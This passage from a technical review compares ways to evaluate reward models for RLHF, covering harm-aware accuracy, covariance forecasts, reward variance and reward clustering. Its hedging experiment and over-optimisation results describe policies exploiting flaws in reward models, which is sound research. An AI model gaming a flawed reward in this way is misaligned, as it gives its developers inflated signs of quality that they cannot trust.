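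The beneficial errors are less obvious. Suppose the best response has utility 1 and a probability of 1%, a mediocre one has utility 0.8 and a probability of 20%, and 79 bad ones have utility −1 and a probability of 1% each. The average utility is −0.62. If the rewards equal the utilities, the mediocre response's logit rises at a rate of 0.20 × 1.42 = 0.284 and the best one's at 0.01 × 1.62 = 0.016. The mediocre response's logit rises so much faster that the best response's probability falls at first. Once the policy writes the mediocre response almost every time, it has little left to learn from and can keep writing that response for a long time.

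Now suppose a faulty reward model gives the mediocre response −1 as well. The average reward drops to −0.98, and only the best response has a reward above it, so training moves straight towards that response. Shang and colleagues prove that the time this mistake saves has no upper limit as the best response's starting probability approaches zero.

By the same reasoning, two kinds of error are harmful. If a bad response gets a higher reward than the best one, the policy may end up writing it. If a common bad response gets a middling reward, the policy may keep writing it for a while, which delays improvement.

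The proofs assume a single prompt, a very simple policy and exact gradients. The conclusion can also reverse if the mediocre response has much in common with the best one, because learning one can help the policy learn the other. Shang and colleagues found support for both points when they asked Qwen3-1.7B to satisfy two constraints at once, such as starting with a verb. When the model already met one constraint far more often than the other, giving half the reward for meeting just one could lead it to learn only the easy constraint, while rewarding only full success taught it both. In other cases, giving half the reward worked well and rewarding only full success failed.

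Some evidence also suggests that wrongly approving a failure does more harm than wrongly rejecting a success. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) trained agents to operate phone apps using rewards from four sources. Two judges were both 88.8% accurate, but 94% of one judge's approvals were correct, compared with 80% of the other's. The agent trained with the stricter judge reached a best success rate of 42.6%, compared with 39.9% for the agent trained with the other. By the final checkpoint, however, the two agents tied on the full set of tasks.

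### Harm-aware accuracy

Shang and colleagues turn the idea into a measure by forgiving a misranked pair if the worse response scores below the policy's average. For pairs in which a is better than b,

harm-aware accuracy = share of pairs with r(b) < max(r(a), V).

They estimate V by sampling from the policy before training. If a prompt has several worse responses, all of them must score below the larger of r(a) and V.

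ArmoRM's scores on the Wimbledon prompt show how this works. If the policy gives the eight answers equally often, V is 0.047. Both wrong answers score below that (0.035 and 0.031), so training makes both less likely, and harm-aware accuracy is 100%. If the policy gives only Farah, Cabal and Sock, equally often, V is 0.033. Training now makes Sock, the wrong answer, more likely and Farah and Cabal less likely. Harm-aware accuracy is 10/12 = 83%, because ranking Sock above the two right answers now counts as two errors. Ordinary accuracy is 75% in both cases.

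Harm-aware accuracy can count a serious error as correct. When both responses in a reversed pair score below V, training suppresses the better one along with the worse one. This does no harm on the Wimbledon prompt as long as other right answers score above V, but the error is serious if the better response is the only good one. The measure is also not very informative if the test responses are much worse than the policy's own, because nearly every pair then falls below V and counts as correct.

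To test the measure, Shang and colleagues trained four language models, with 1 to 3 billion parameters, using 13 reward models chosen for their wide range of RewardBench 2 scores. They ran each combination three times with RLOO, a policy-gradient algorithm, and used ArmoRM as the gold model. Harm-aware accuracy usually had a higher Spearman correlation with the gain in gold reward than ordinary accuracy did, and choosing the reward model by harm-aware accuracy usually lost less of the achievable gain. The pattern was similar with a different gold model, with another set of prompts, and with a GPT model judging the policies. Giving more weight to responses the policy was likely to write didn't consistently help.

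The improvement is real but small in practice. No version of accuracy reached a correlation of 0.4 in the main experiment, and some correlations were negative. With 13 reward models, a Spearman correlation has to exceed about 0.56 to be unlikely to arise by chance, so none of these measures would be a safe guide for choosing a reward model for a particular policy. Part of what they miss may be reward variance, which is how widely the rewards for a policy's own responses are spread.

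### Forecasting from covariance

A different approach is to calculate what the first steps of training will do. Suppose a small step multiplies each response's probability by 1 + η(r − V), where η is the step size. The policy's average utility then changes by

η · Cov(u, r),

where the covariance is the average of (u − average u) × (r − V) over the policy's responses to the prompt. For three equally likely responses with utilities 0, 2 and 10 and rewards 0, 8 and 10, the covariance is 14.7. Training on utility itself would give 18.7. Utility therefore rises 79% as fast at first as it would with a perfect reward model, even though the reward model ranks every pair correctly. Covariance takes account of the size of errors, how often the policy writes each response, and how widely the rewards are spread.

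*Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this to predict what happens when a developer changes a reward model partway through training. The forecast replaces r with the change in reward, r_new − r_old, and averages the covariance over prompts. It needs only a sample of the policy's responses, their scores from the old and new reward models, and an estimate of their quality. The study used the average of two stronger reward models as that estimate.

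The researchers made eight edited versions of a reward model that placed more or less value on headings, lists, closing summaries and lists of resources. Starting from each of six partly trained copies of a 1.7-billion-parameter model, they trained for 200 more steps with each version and with an unedited control. They fixed their forecasts before these 54 runs began. They left two edits out of the analysis because the responses grew uncontrollably.

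The forecast ranked the other six edits almost perfectly over steps 20 to 30. Its Spearman correlation was 0.94 with the gap between the original reward model's score and the gold score. This gap grows when a policy exploits the reward model's faults. With six edits, a correlation of 0.94 means one neighbouring pair was out of order. The forecast's correlation with gold reward was 0.89.

By steps 160 to 200, the ranking by that gap had reversed, and its correlation with the forecast was −0.77. A short trial run would have misled the developers as badly as the forecast, because the ranking observed around step 25 also had a correlation of −0.77 with the later one. The ranking also reversed when Wang and colleagues equalised the spread of the rewards, and when they switched to GRPO. The policy's style was more predictable than its quality, since the covariance of each formatting feature with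 the change in reward still predicted how headings, lists and length would change at step 200.

Forecasts stayed accurate for longer when the reward model was replaced outright. In tests of three upgrades, trained on more data or from a different base model, the forecast correctly predicted whether quality would rise or fall in all nine early comparisons, and its ordering of the upgrades was still correct at step 200. A random ordering of three upgrades would be correct one time in six, so this is encouraging but not strong evidence.

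The reversals seem to result from how far the policy moves during training. Policies moved furthest after edits that lowered the value of headings, which they had been using heavily. In a follow-up experiment, Wang and colleagues recomputed the covariance between formatting and the change in reward at step 400 after such an edit. It had doubled under one KL penalty and changed sign under a weaker one. A developer can account for this by resampling from the policy at later checkpoints and recomputing the forecast, but so far nobody can predict before training when the forecast will stop being accurate.

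## Whether equal rewards for equal responses help training

Specificity matters in training only if giving equally good responses equal rewards leads to better policies. The covariance forecast gives a reason to doubt this. Cov(u, r) can't exceed the standard deviation of utility times the standard deviation of reward, so a reward model that gives nearly the same score to everything a policy writes can raise utility only slowly at first, however well it ranks the responses. Razin and colleagues build a theory on this point and conclude that a good reward model has to spread out the rewards it gives. Viswanathan and colleagues agree that some spread is useful, but argue that the policy can exploit differences in reward between equally good responses.

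### Reward variance and training time

For one prompt and one policy, Razin and colleagues define reward variance as

Var(r) = E[(r(y) − V)²] = ½ · E[(r(a) − r(b))²],

where V is the policy's average reward and a and b are two independent responses from the policy. The second form shows that variance measures how far apart the reward model puts the responses that this policy tends to write. The same reward model can have high variance for one policy and low variance for another.

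Their first theorem gives a minimum training time. For expected reward to rise by a fixed amount, policy-gradient training needs at least

constant / (average reward variance)^(1/3),

where the average runs over the training prompts and the variance is that of the starting policy. The bound applies to true utility as well as to the reward itself, with or without a KL penalty. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes the minimum time ten times as long. Earlier work had shown that the gradient is small when variance is low, but a small gradient could still grow quickly. The new part of the proof shows that the higher derivatives are small too, so the policy can't move quickly out of the flat region.

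The bound is too loose to predict how long a real training run will take. Its constant is at most 1/(8L²J²), where L is the maximum response length in tokens and J measures how strongly the policy's outputs change with its parameters. The minimum time is therefore tiny for long responses. High variance also does not guarantee fast training.

The second theorem compares an accurate reward model with an inaccurate one. Suppose a policy writes five responses equally often.

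| Utility | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate model's reward | 0 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Inaccurate model's reward | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0 | 1 |

The accurate model ranks all ten pairs correctly. The inaccurate model correctly ranks only the four pairs that include the best response, so its accuracy is 40%. But its covariance with utility is 0.384, compared with 0.02 for the accurate model, so utility initially rises 19 times as fast.

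Razin and colleagues prove that such a contrast exists for every starting policy. Training with one reward model, which has perfect accuracy, takes arbitrarily long to raise utility by a given amount. The other reward model ranks every pair of responses in the wrong order except the pairs that include one particular good response. With n possible responses, its accuracy is at most 2/n, which is practically zero for text, but training with it takes time at most proportional to one over the good response's starting probability.

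Multiplying the accurate model's rewards by 100 would solve the problem in the table. This is less certain to work in practice, because training estimates the gradient from samples, and the multiplication also magnifies the sampling noise. In preliminary experiments, rescaling the rewards didn't change the trends Razin and colleagues found. Putting all reward models on a common scale doesn't solve the problem either, because a reward model can use most of its range on responses the policy almost never produces and give nearly equal scores to the rest.

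These results don't make accuracy undesirable. At almost any level of accuracy, some reward models train a policy quickly and others slowly, and a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-N selection. The second theorem assumes exact gradients and a policy with a separate adjustable number for every response, which is much simpler than a language model.

### Six reward models with different variance

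To test the theory, Razin and colleagues used Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, as the policy and ArmoRM as the gold reward model. They trained five reward models on pairs that ArmoRM had labelled. These models differed in the share of prompts whose pairs came from the policy, which ranged from 0 to 100%. The other pairs came from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of other models' responses. A sixth reward model was ArmoRM with its reward gaps compressed and its rankings unchanged. They put all the rewards on the same scale, then trained the policy with each reward model for six epochs, using RLOO.

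| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% policy pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Compressed ArmoRM | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM itself | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

After one epoch, reward variance had a Pearson correlation of 0.83 with the gain in gold reward, compared with −0.28 for accuracy on the policy's responses. The best predictor was an average of variance and accuracy, with accuracy measured on both the policy's responses and other responses. Its correlation with the gain was 0.94. Training on compressed ArmoRM raised gold reward much more slowly than training on less accurate models. In the first couple of epochs, training on one of the learned reward models raised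 ArmoRM's score faster than training on ArmoRM itself. But with longer training, gold reward levelled off sooner under the learned models and sometimes fell.

Six reward models are too few to estimate a correlation reliably. The Spearman correlation between variance and the gain in gold reward was 0.71, but with six models it would have to reach about 0.89 to be unlikely to arise by chance. The negative correlation for accuracy also depends on compressed ArmoRM, which Razin and colleagues built to be accurate and slow. They acknowledge that the sign can change with the choice of reward models.

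A second experiment used four public reward models and several policies. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every policy, and training with it raised its own reward the most. But it was inaccurate, so gold reward didn't rise as much. The reward model that produced the highest gold reward differed between policies.

These experiments can't distinguish useful spread in rewards from useless spread, because their gold model, ArmoRM, scores responses so finely that two almost never tie. The experiments treat every difference between its scores as a difference in utility. On the Wimbledon prompt, a policy that learned to answer "Novak Djokovic" instead of "Juan Sebastián Cabal" would count as having improved by 0.053, although both answers are right.

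### Variance between and within utility classes

Viswanathan and colleagues argue that the source of the variance matters more than its amount. To separate the sources, group the policy's responses to a prompt by utility class. Let p_c be the probability that the policy writes a response from class c, m_c the average reward in that class, and v_c the variance of the rewards within it. For a response in class c,

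r − V = (m_c − V) + (r − m_c).

Squaring this and averaging over all responses gives

Var(r) = Σ p_c · (m_c − V)² + Σ p_c · v_c.

The cross term is zero because r − m_c averages to zero within each class. The first sum is the variance between classes, and the second is the variance within them.

On the Wimbledon prompt, if the policy gives the eight answers equally often, only 18% of the variance in ArmoRM's rewards comes from the difference between right and wrong answers. The other 82% comes from differences among answers of the same class, mostly among the right ones. For the perfect ranker with uniform noise, the difference between right and wrong answers accounts for 75% of the variance if the two are equally common, and the remaining quarter is unrelated to quality.

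Utility is constant within a class, so r − m_c has no covariance with it. It follows that

Cov(u, r) = Cov(u, m_c).

Within-class variance therefore does not contribute to the first increase in utility. This narrows the argument for high variance, since a reward model may have a large total variance but very little of the kind that raises utility.

The within-class part still changes the policy by making some equally good responses more likely than others. This does no harm on a single prompt, but a language model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so a phrase that gets a slightly higher reward on one prompt can become more common on others where it does harm. *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* gives independent evidence that variation in rewards can be harmful. It traces over-optimisation mainly to excessive variation in the length of the reward model's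 internal state vectors, and proposes penalising the reward model during training when the rewards in a batch don't sum to zero.

The two kinds of variance have different effects in different algorithms. RLOO uses the reward gaps as they are, so the amount of between-class variance determines how fast utility rises at first. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. With two utility classes, the initial rate is then roughly proportional to

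√(between-class variance / total variance).

Under GRPO, the share of variance between classes matters, and making all the gaps between scores larger has no effect. For ArmoRM on the Wimbledon prompt, this share is 0.42. Splitting its scores into two levels at 0.04 raises the share to 0.58, because the split removes more variance within classes than between them.

GRPO's rescaling of rewards does the most harm when all the sampled responses to a prompt are equally good. The policy then learns as much from noise in the rewards on an easy prompt as from real differences in quality on other prompts. If the responses received equal rewards, the easy prompt would not change the policy.

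### How reward clustering works

Viswanathan and colleagues create such ties by processing the rewards during training, without changing the reward model. For each group of responses to a prompt, the procedure is:

1. Score every response.
2. Score each response four more times with dropout, which switches off a random 2% of the network's units on each pass. The standard deviation σ of these scores serves as an estimate of the uncertainty in the reward.
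3. For each pair of responses, treat the two rewards as independent normal variables and compute the probability that they lie within Δ of each other:
 P = Φ((Δ − g)/s) − Φ((−Δ − g)/s), where g is the reward gap and s = √(σ_i² + σ_j²).
4. Start with every response in its own cluster and merge clusters step by step. A merger is allowed only if every pair in the new cluster has P above a threshold p*. This rule is known as complete linkage.
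5. Order the clusters by average reward and replace each response's reward with the rank of its cluster, so that neighbouring clusters are exactly 1 apart.

For example, Skywork V1 gives seven of the Wimbledon answers these rewards: Djokovic −1.3, Strýcová −1.7, Hsieh −8.2, Cabal −15.4, Sock −18.8, Farah −19.3 and Hingis −21.9. For this reward model, Δ = 10 and p* = 0.8. If dropout gives every reward a standard deviation of 1, two rewards can share a cluster when they are less than about 8.8 apart. The procedure puts Djokovic, Strýcová and Hsieh in the upper cluster and the other four in the lower one. Discriminative ability falls from 90% to 60%, and specificity rises from 0 to 45%. Sock and Farah, the only pair ranked in the wrong order, are now tied.

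Hsieh and Cabal are in different clusters even though there is a 98% probability that their rewards lie within Δ of each other. Some arbitrary divisions like this are unavoidable because ties under a tolerance aren't transitive. They also make a response's final score depend on which other responses the policy sampled with it.

Uncertainty from the dropout step can prevent two rewards from being merged, but it can never cause a merger. If the rewards are less than Δ apart, more uncertainty lowers P, and if they are further apart, P can't exceed 50%, which is below every threshold in the paper. With p* = 0.8, even two identical rewards stay separate if their standard deviations exceed about 0.55Δ. One would expect uncertainty to make a merger more likely, since an uncertain difference is a better candidate for a tie. In effect, clustering applies a fixed tolerance slightly below Δ, which may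 be why the number of dropout passes made no difference when Viswanathan and colleagues varied it from 3 to 12.

That comparison lists a specificity of 43.6% for Skywork V1 with the default four passes, but the main results give 52.5%. The two measurements must have differed in some other setting. The lower figure is barely above the 42.4% for the unprocessed rewards.

Clustering makes GRPO training about 15% slower. It also somewhat reduces discriminative ability, which Viswanathan and colleagues measured on the Ties subset from Malik and colleagues, again with a tolerance of 0.10.

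| Reward model | D, raw | D, clustered | Specificity, raw | Specificity, clustered | Accuracy check, raw | Accuracy check, clustered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 99.2% | 97.4% | 42.4% | 52.5% | 99.0% | 74.5% |
| Skywork V2 | 98.1% | 96.0% | 45.2% | 50.4% | 88.2% | 67.7% |
| GRM | 97.0% | 82.6% | 41.4% | 78.5% | 83.3% | 35.3% |
| ArmoRM | 93.3% | 85.4% | 35.4% | 56.0% | 68.6% | 36.3% |

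The combined score rises for all four models, with the largest gain for GRM, from 69.2% to 80.6%. But the share of pairs in which GRM does not score the right answer clearly above the wrong one grows from 3% to 17%. Results on the accuracy check worsen more, because a single tie between a right and a wrong answer fails the whole prompt. A simpler method, which splits each prompt's rewards at the median, has a specificity of about 60% but a discriminative ability of only 66% to 68%.

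Since specificity has no value for best-of-N, the case for this trade depends on the training experiments.

### A planted preference for hedging

In the first experiment, Viswanathan and colleagues planted a flaw in reward models and checked whether a policy would exploit it. They sampled responses from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to prompts with checkable instructions, then sorted them by whether they followed the instructions and whether they used hedging words such as "possibly" and "maybe". Most training pairs matched a correct response with an incorrect one in the same style. The rest contained two responses that were both correct or both incorrect, with the hedged one labelled as better. These hedging pairs made up 10% of the data for one reward model and 20% for another.

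With 20% hedging pairs, policies trained on the raw reward first became better at following instructions, then got worse as they filled their answers with hedging words. One prompt was a riddle about something easy to get into but hard to get out of. After 32 training steps, the policy trained on the raw reward answered that it was a casino, or possibly a nightclub or a bar. By step 112, it was using "possibly" where the word made no sense. With clustered rewards, the policy gave the same answer at steps 64 and 112. Clustering allowed some extra hedging overall, but the policies kept their ability to follow instructions.

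With 10% hedging pairs, the raw reward still eventually lowered performance, though less sharply. Clipping the most extreme rewards worked well at 10% but very badly at 20%. Viswanathan and colleagues suggest that once the flaw influences the reward enough, clipping removes more of the useful reward than of the flaw.

The experiment shows how within-class variance can harm training. Hedging raises the reward on every prompt, while following instructions requires a different solution each time, so the policy can learn to hedge faster than it learns to follow instructions. Real reward models have similar flaws. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues measured five high-quality reward models and found that biases involving length, flattery and overconfidence persist.

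The set-up favours clustering, which can remove a bonus only if the bonus is small compared with the reward gap between good and bad responses. The Bradley-Terry loss doesn't guarantee that the bonus will be this small, because unanimous choices produce large gaps and every hedging pair in the data favours the hedged response. Clustering would not remove a bonus larger than Δ and could turn it into a difference of a whole rank.

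### Four real reward models on three tasks

The second experiment used the four public reward models from the table. Viswanathan and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with GRPO, sampling eight responses per prompt, on 30,000 prompts from mathematics and instruction-following datasets and 30,000 from real chatbot conversations. The policy learned only from the reward model's scores, even where a program could have checked the answer. They used two KL penalties and three random seeds for each setting, and tested the trained models on IFEval (checkable instructions), GSM8K (school word problems) and MATH (competition problems).

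That makes 24 comparisons between raw and clustered rewards. Clustering did better by more than one standard deviation in 10 of them, and Viswanathan and colleagues count the other 14 as unchanged. On MATH, for example, the untrained policy scored 47.2.

| Reward model | Raw, β = 0.01 | Clustered, β = 0.01 | Raw, β = 0.05 | Clustered, β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 48.0 ± 1.3 | 49.6 ± 0.5 | 51.9 ± 0.3 | 52.6 ± 0.4 |
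| Skywork V2 | 50.1 ± 1.6 | 47.8 ± 1.5 | 51.6 ± 0.8 | 33.4 ± 28.3 |
| GRM | 39.5 ± 0.9 | 45.9 ± 1.4 | 48.5 ± 0.3 | 49.0 ± 0.5 |
| ArmoRM | 19.1 ± 27.0 | 38.0 ± 2.3 | 20.8 ± 16.8 | 45.1 ± 1.5 |

With Skywork V2 and the stronger penalty, clustering lowered the average from 51.6 to 33.4. The standard deviation of 28.3 over three runs is consistent with two runs near 50 and one near 1. Viswanathan and colleagues confirm that one run failed because the policy answered the worked examples in its prompt instead of the question. They point out that policies trained on raw rewards fail in the same way, and the ArmoRM results support this. Still, it is odd to call an 18-point fall "unchanged" when the standard deviation that keeps it from counting as a change is large because one run collapsed.

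With the weaker penalty, Skywork V2 lost 2.3 points, which is more than either standard deviation. This loss seems not to count as a regression because the published table counts a difference only if the ranges of one standard deviation around the two means don't overlap. If clustering had no effect and scores were normally distributed, this rule would show an improvement in about one comparison in 24, and a regression equally often. Ten improvements are therefore far more than chance would produce, even allowing for some dependence between the comparisons. The absence of regressions is much weaker evidence, because with three seeds the rule would detect a true loss of one standard deviation less than a quarter of the time.

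Much of clustering's benefit on MATH came from preventing training from lowering the policy's score. With the weaker KL penalty, training on raw GRM rewards left the policy nearly eight points below its starting score, and clustering recovered most of that loss. The stronger penalty also recovered most of it, bringing the raw result to 48.5, higher than clustering achieved with the weaker penalty. For ArmoRM, the stronger penalty hardly helped, but clustering helped a lot. Skywork V1 was the only reward model that left the policy above its starting score in all four settings, and its largest gain from clustering was between one and two points.

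Clustering seems to help training more when it raises specificity more. It raised specificity least for Skywork V2, by five points, and that reward model also had the fewest gains in training. But besides creating ties, clustering replaces rewards with ranks, which removes outliers and makes all the steps between clusters the same size. To isolate the effect of ties, one could compare clustering with plain ranks, which equalise the steps but keep every response separate.

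### Finer ratings from language-model judges

*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence for the opposite approach. It studies language models that judge answers to open-ended medical and scientific questions. The judge checks each answer against a list of weighted criteria for that question, one at a time, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria that the answer meets. In one version the judge answers true or false for each criterion, and in the other it gives a rating from 0 to 10.

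Zhang and colleagues trained two small policies, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Qwen3-1.7B, using GRPO with eight responses per question. Two models served as judges, and a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B, graded the trained policies on four test sets. Ratings produced fewer ties than true/false verdicts in all eight training settings. In seven of them, ratings also produced fewer groups in which all eight responses had the same reward, so the policy learned nothing from them.

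Policies trained on ratings scored higher in 10 of 16 comparisons. A result at least that good would occur by chance 23% of the time if neither method were better. With GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, they scored higher in seven of eight comparisons, but most of the gains were small. The largest was from 0.557 to 0.589 on ResearchQA, a test of scholarly questions. With the weaker judge, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, they scored higher in only three of eight. Under the overlap rule that seems to underlie the clustering results, four comparisons show an improvement, one shows a regression and 11 show no clear difference.

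Ratings didn't make the judges more accurate. With GPT-OSS-20B, agreement with the majority verdict of three stronger models fell in all four settings, yet the policies usually improved. This fits Razin and colleagues' theory that a less accurate reward can train a policy better if it separates the policy's responses more.

Two other experiments in the study complicate that interpretation. When the judge checked all the criteria in one call, ties became more common in seven of eight settings, and the resulting policies were better in only six of 16 comparisons. But the judge's accuracy also fell in seven of eight settings, so the additional ties may not explain this result. Factors other than reward resolution clearly matter too, since asking the judge for its verdict before its explanation produced the best policies in 12 of 16 cases without consistently changing how often ties occurred.

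### Reconciling the results

The most likely explanation for the disagreement is that one of the original rewards separated too many responses and the other too few. A reward model almost never gives two responses the same score, so many of its score differences are between equally good responses, and clustering mainly removes those differences. A true/false judge gives the same score to an answer that barely meets a criterion and one that meets it fully. Finer ratings can separate the two, which adds variance between utility classes. If this explanation is right, clustering and finer ratings both raise the useful share of the variance. Zhang and colleagues report how many responses tied, but confirming the explanation would also require knowing how many of the tied responses were equally good.

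The tasks also differ in how finely the utility of responses varies. Many of a policy's responses to a mathematics problem are equal in utility because each answer is either right or wrong. Medical answers can meet each of ten criteria to a different degree, so giving equal rewards to answers of nearly the same quality would discard information about which is better.

Training algorithms can't explain why clustering and finer ratings both helped, because both studies used GRPO with eight responses. They may explain part of the difference from Razin and colleagues, whose main experiments used RLOO. With RLOO, a reward model with small gaps trains slowly. GRPO rescales the gaps, which removes much of that disadvantage and makes noise among equally good responses more harmful. (Razin and colleagues also ran GRPO, but for the comparison of public reward models.)

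Spread in rewards can speed up early training and still do harm later. The correlations between variance and gold reward describe the first epoch, whereas the hedging policies got worse only after an initial improvement. Clustering could instead stop learning too soon. As a policy improves, its responses may become so similar in reward that they all fall within a fixed Δ and form a single cluster, which stops training on that prompt. This would keep the policy from exploiting noise but also prevent further improvement. Viswanathan and colleagues acknowledge that slower learning could lower a model's peak ability.

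The theorems don't conflict. Razin and colleagues define accuracy with the three-valued sign, so a perfectly accurate reward model must also give equally good responses equal rewards. Training with it is slow only because the reward gaps between classes of equally good responses are small. Clustering would widen those gaps to a full rank, as long as Δ was small enough to keep the classes separate.

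Shang and colleagues prove that a policy can get stuck on mediocre responses, so even variance between classes doesn't always help. In the earlier example with one excellent response, one mediocre one and 79 bad ones, rewards equal to utility have a variance of 0.54, all of it between classes. The faulty rewards in that example have a variance of only 0.04 and initially raise utility about 17 times more slowly, but they can lead to the best response sooner.
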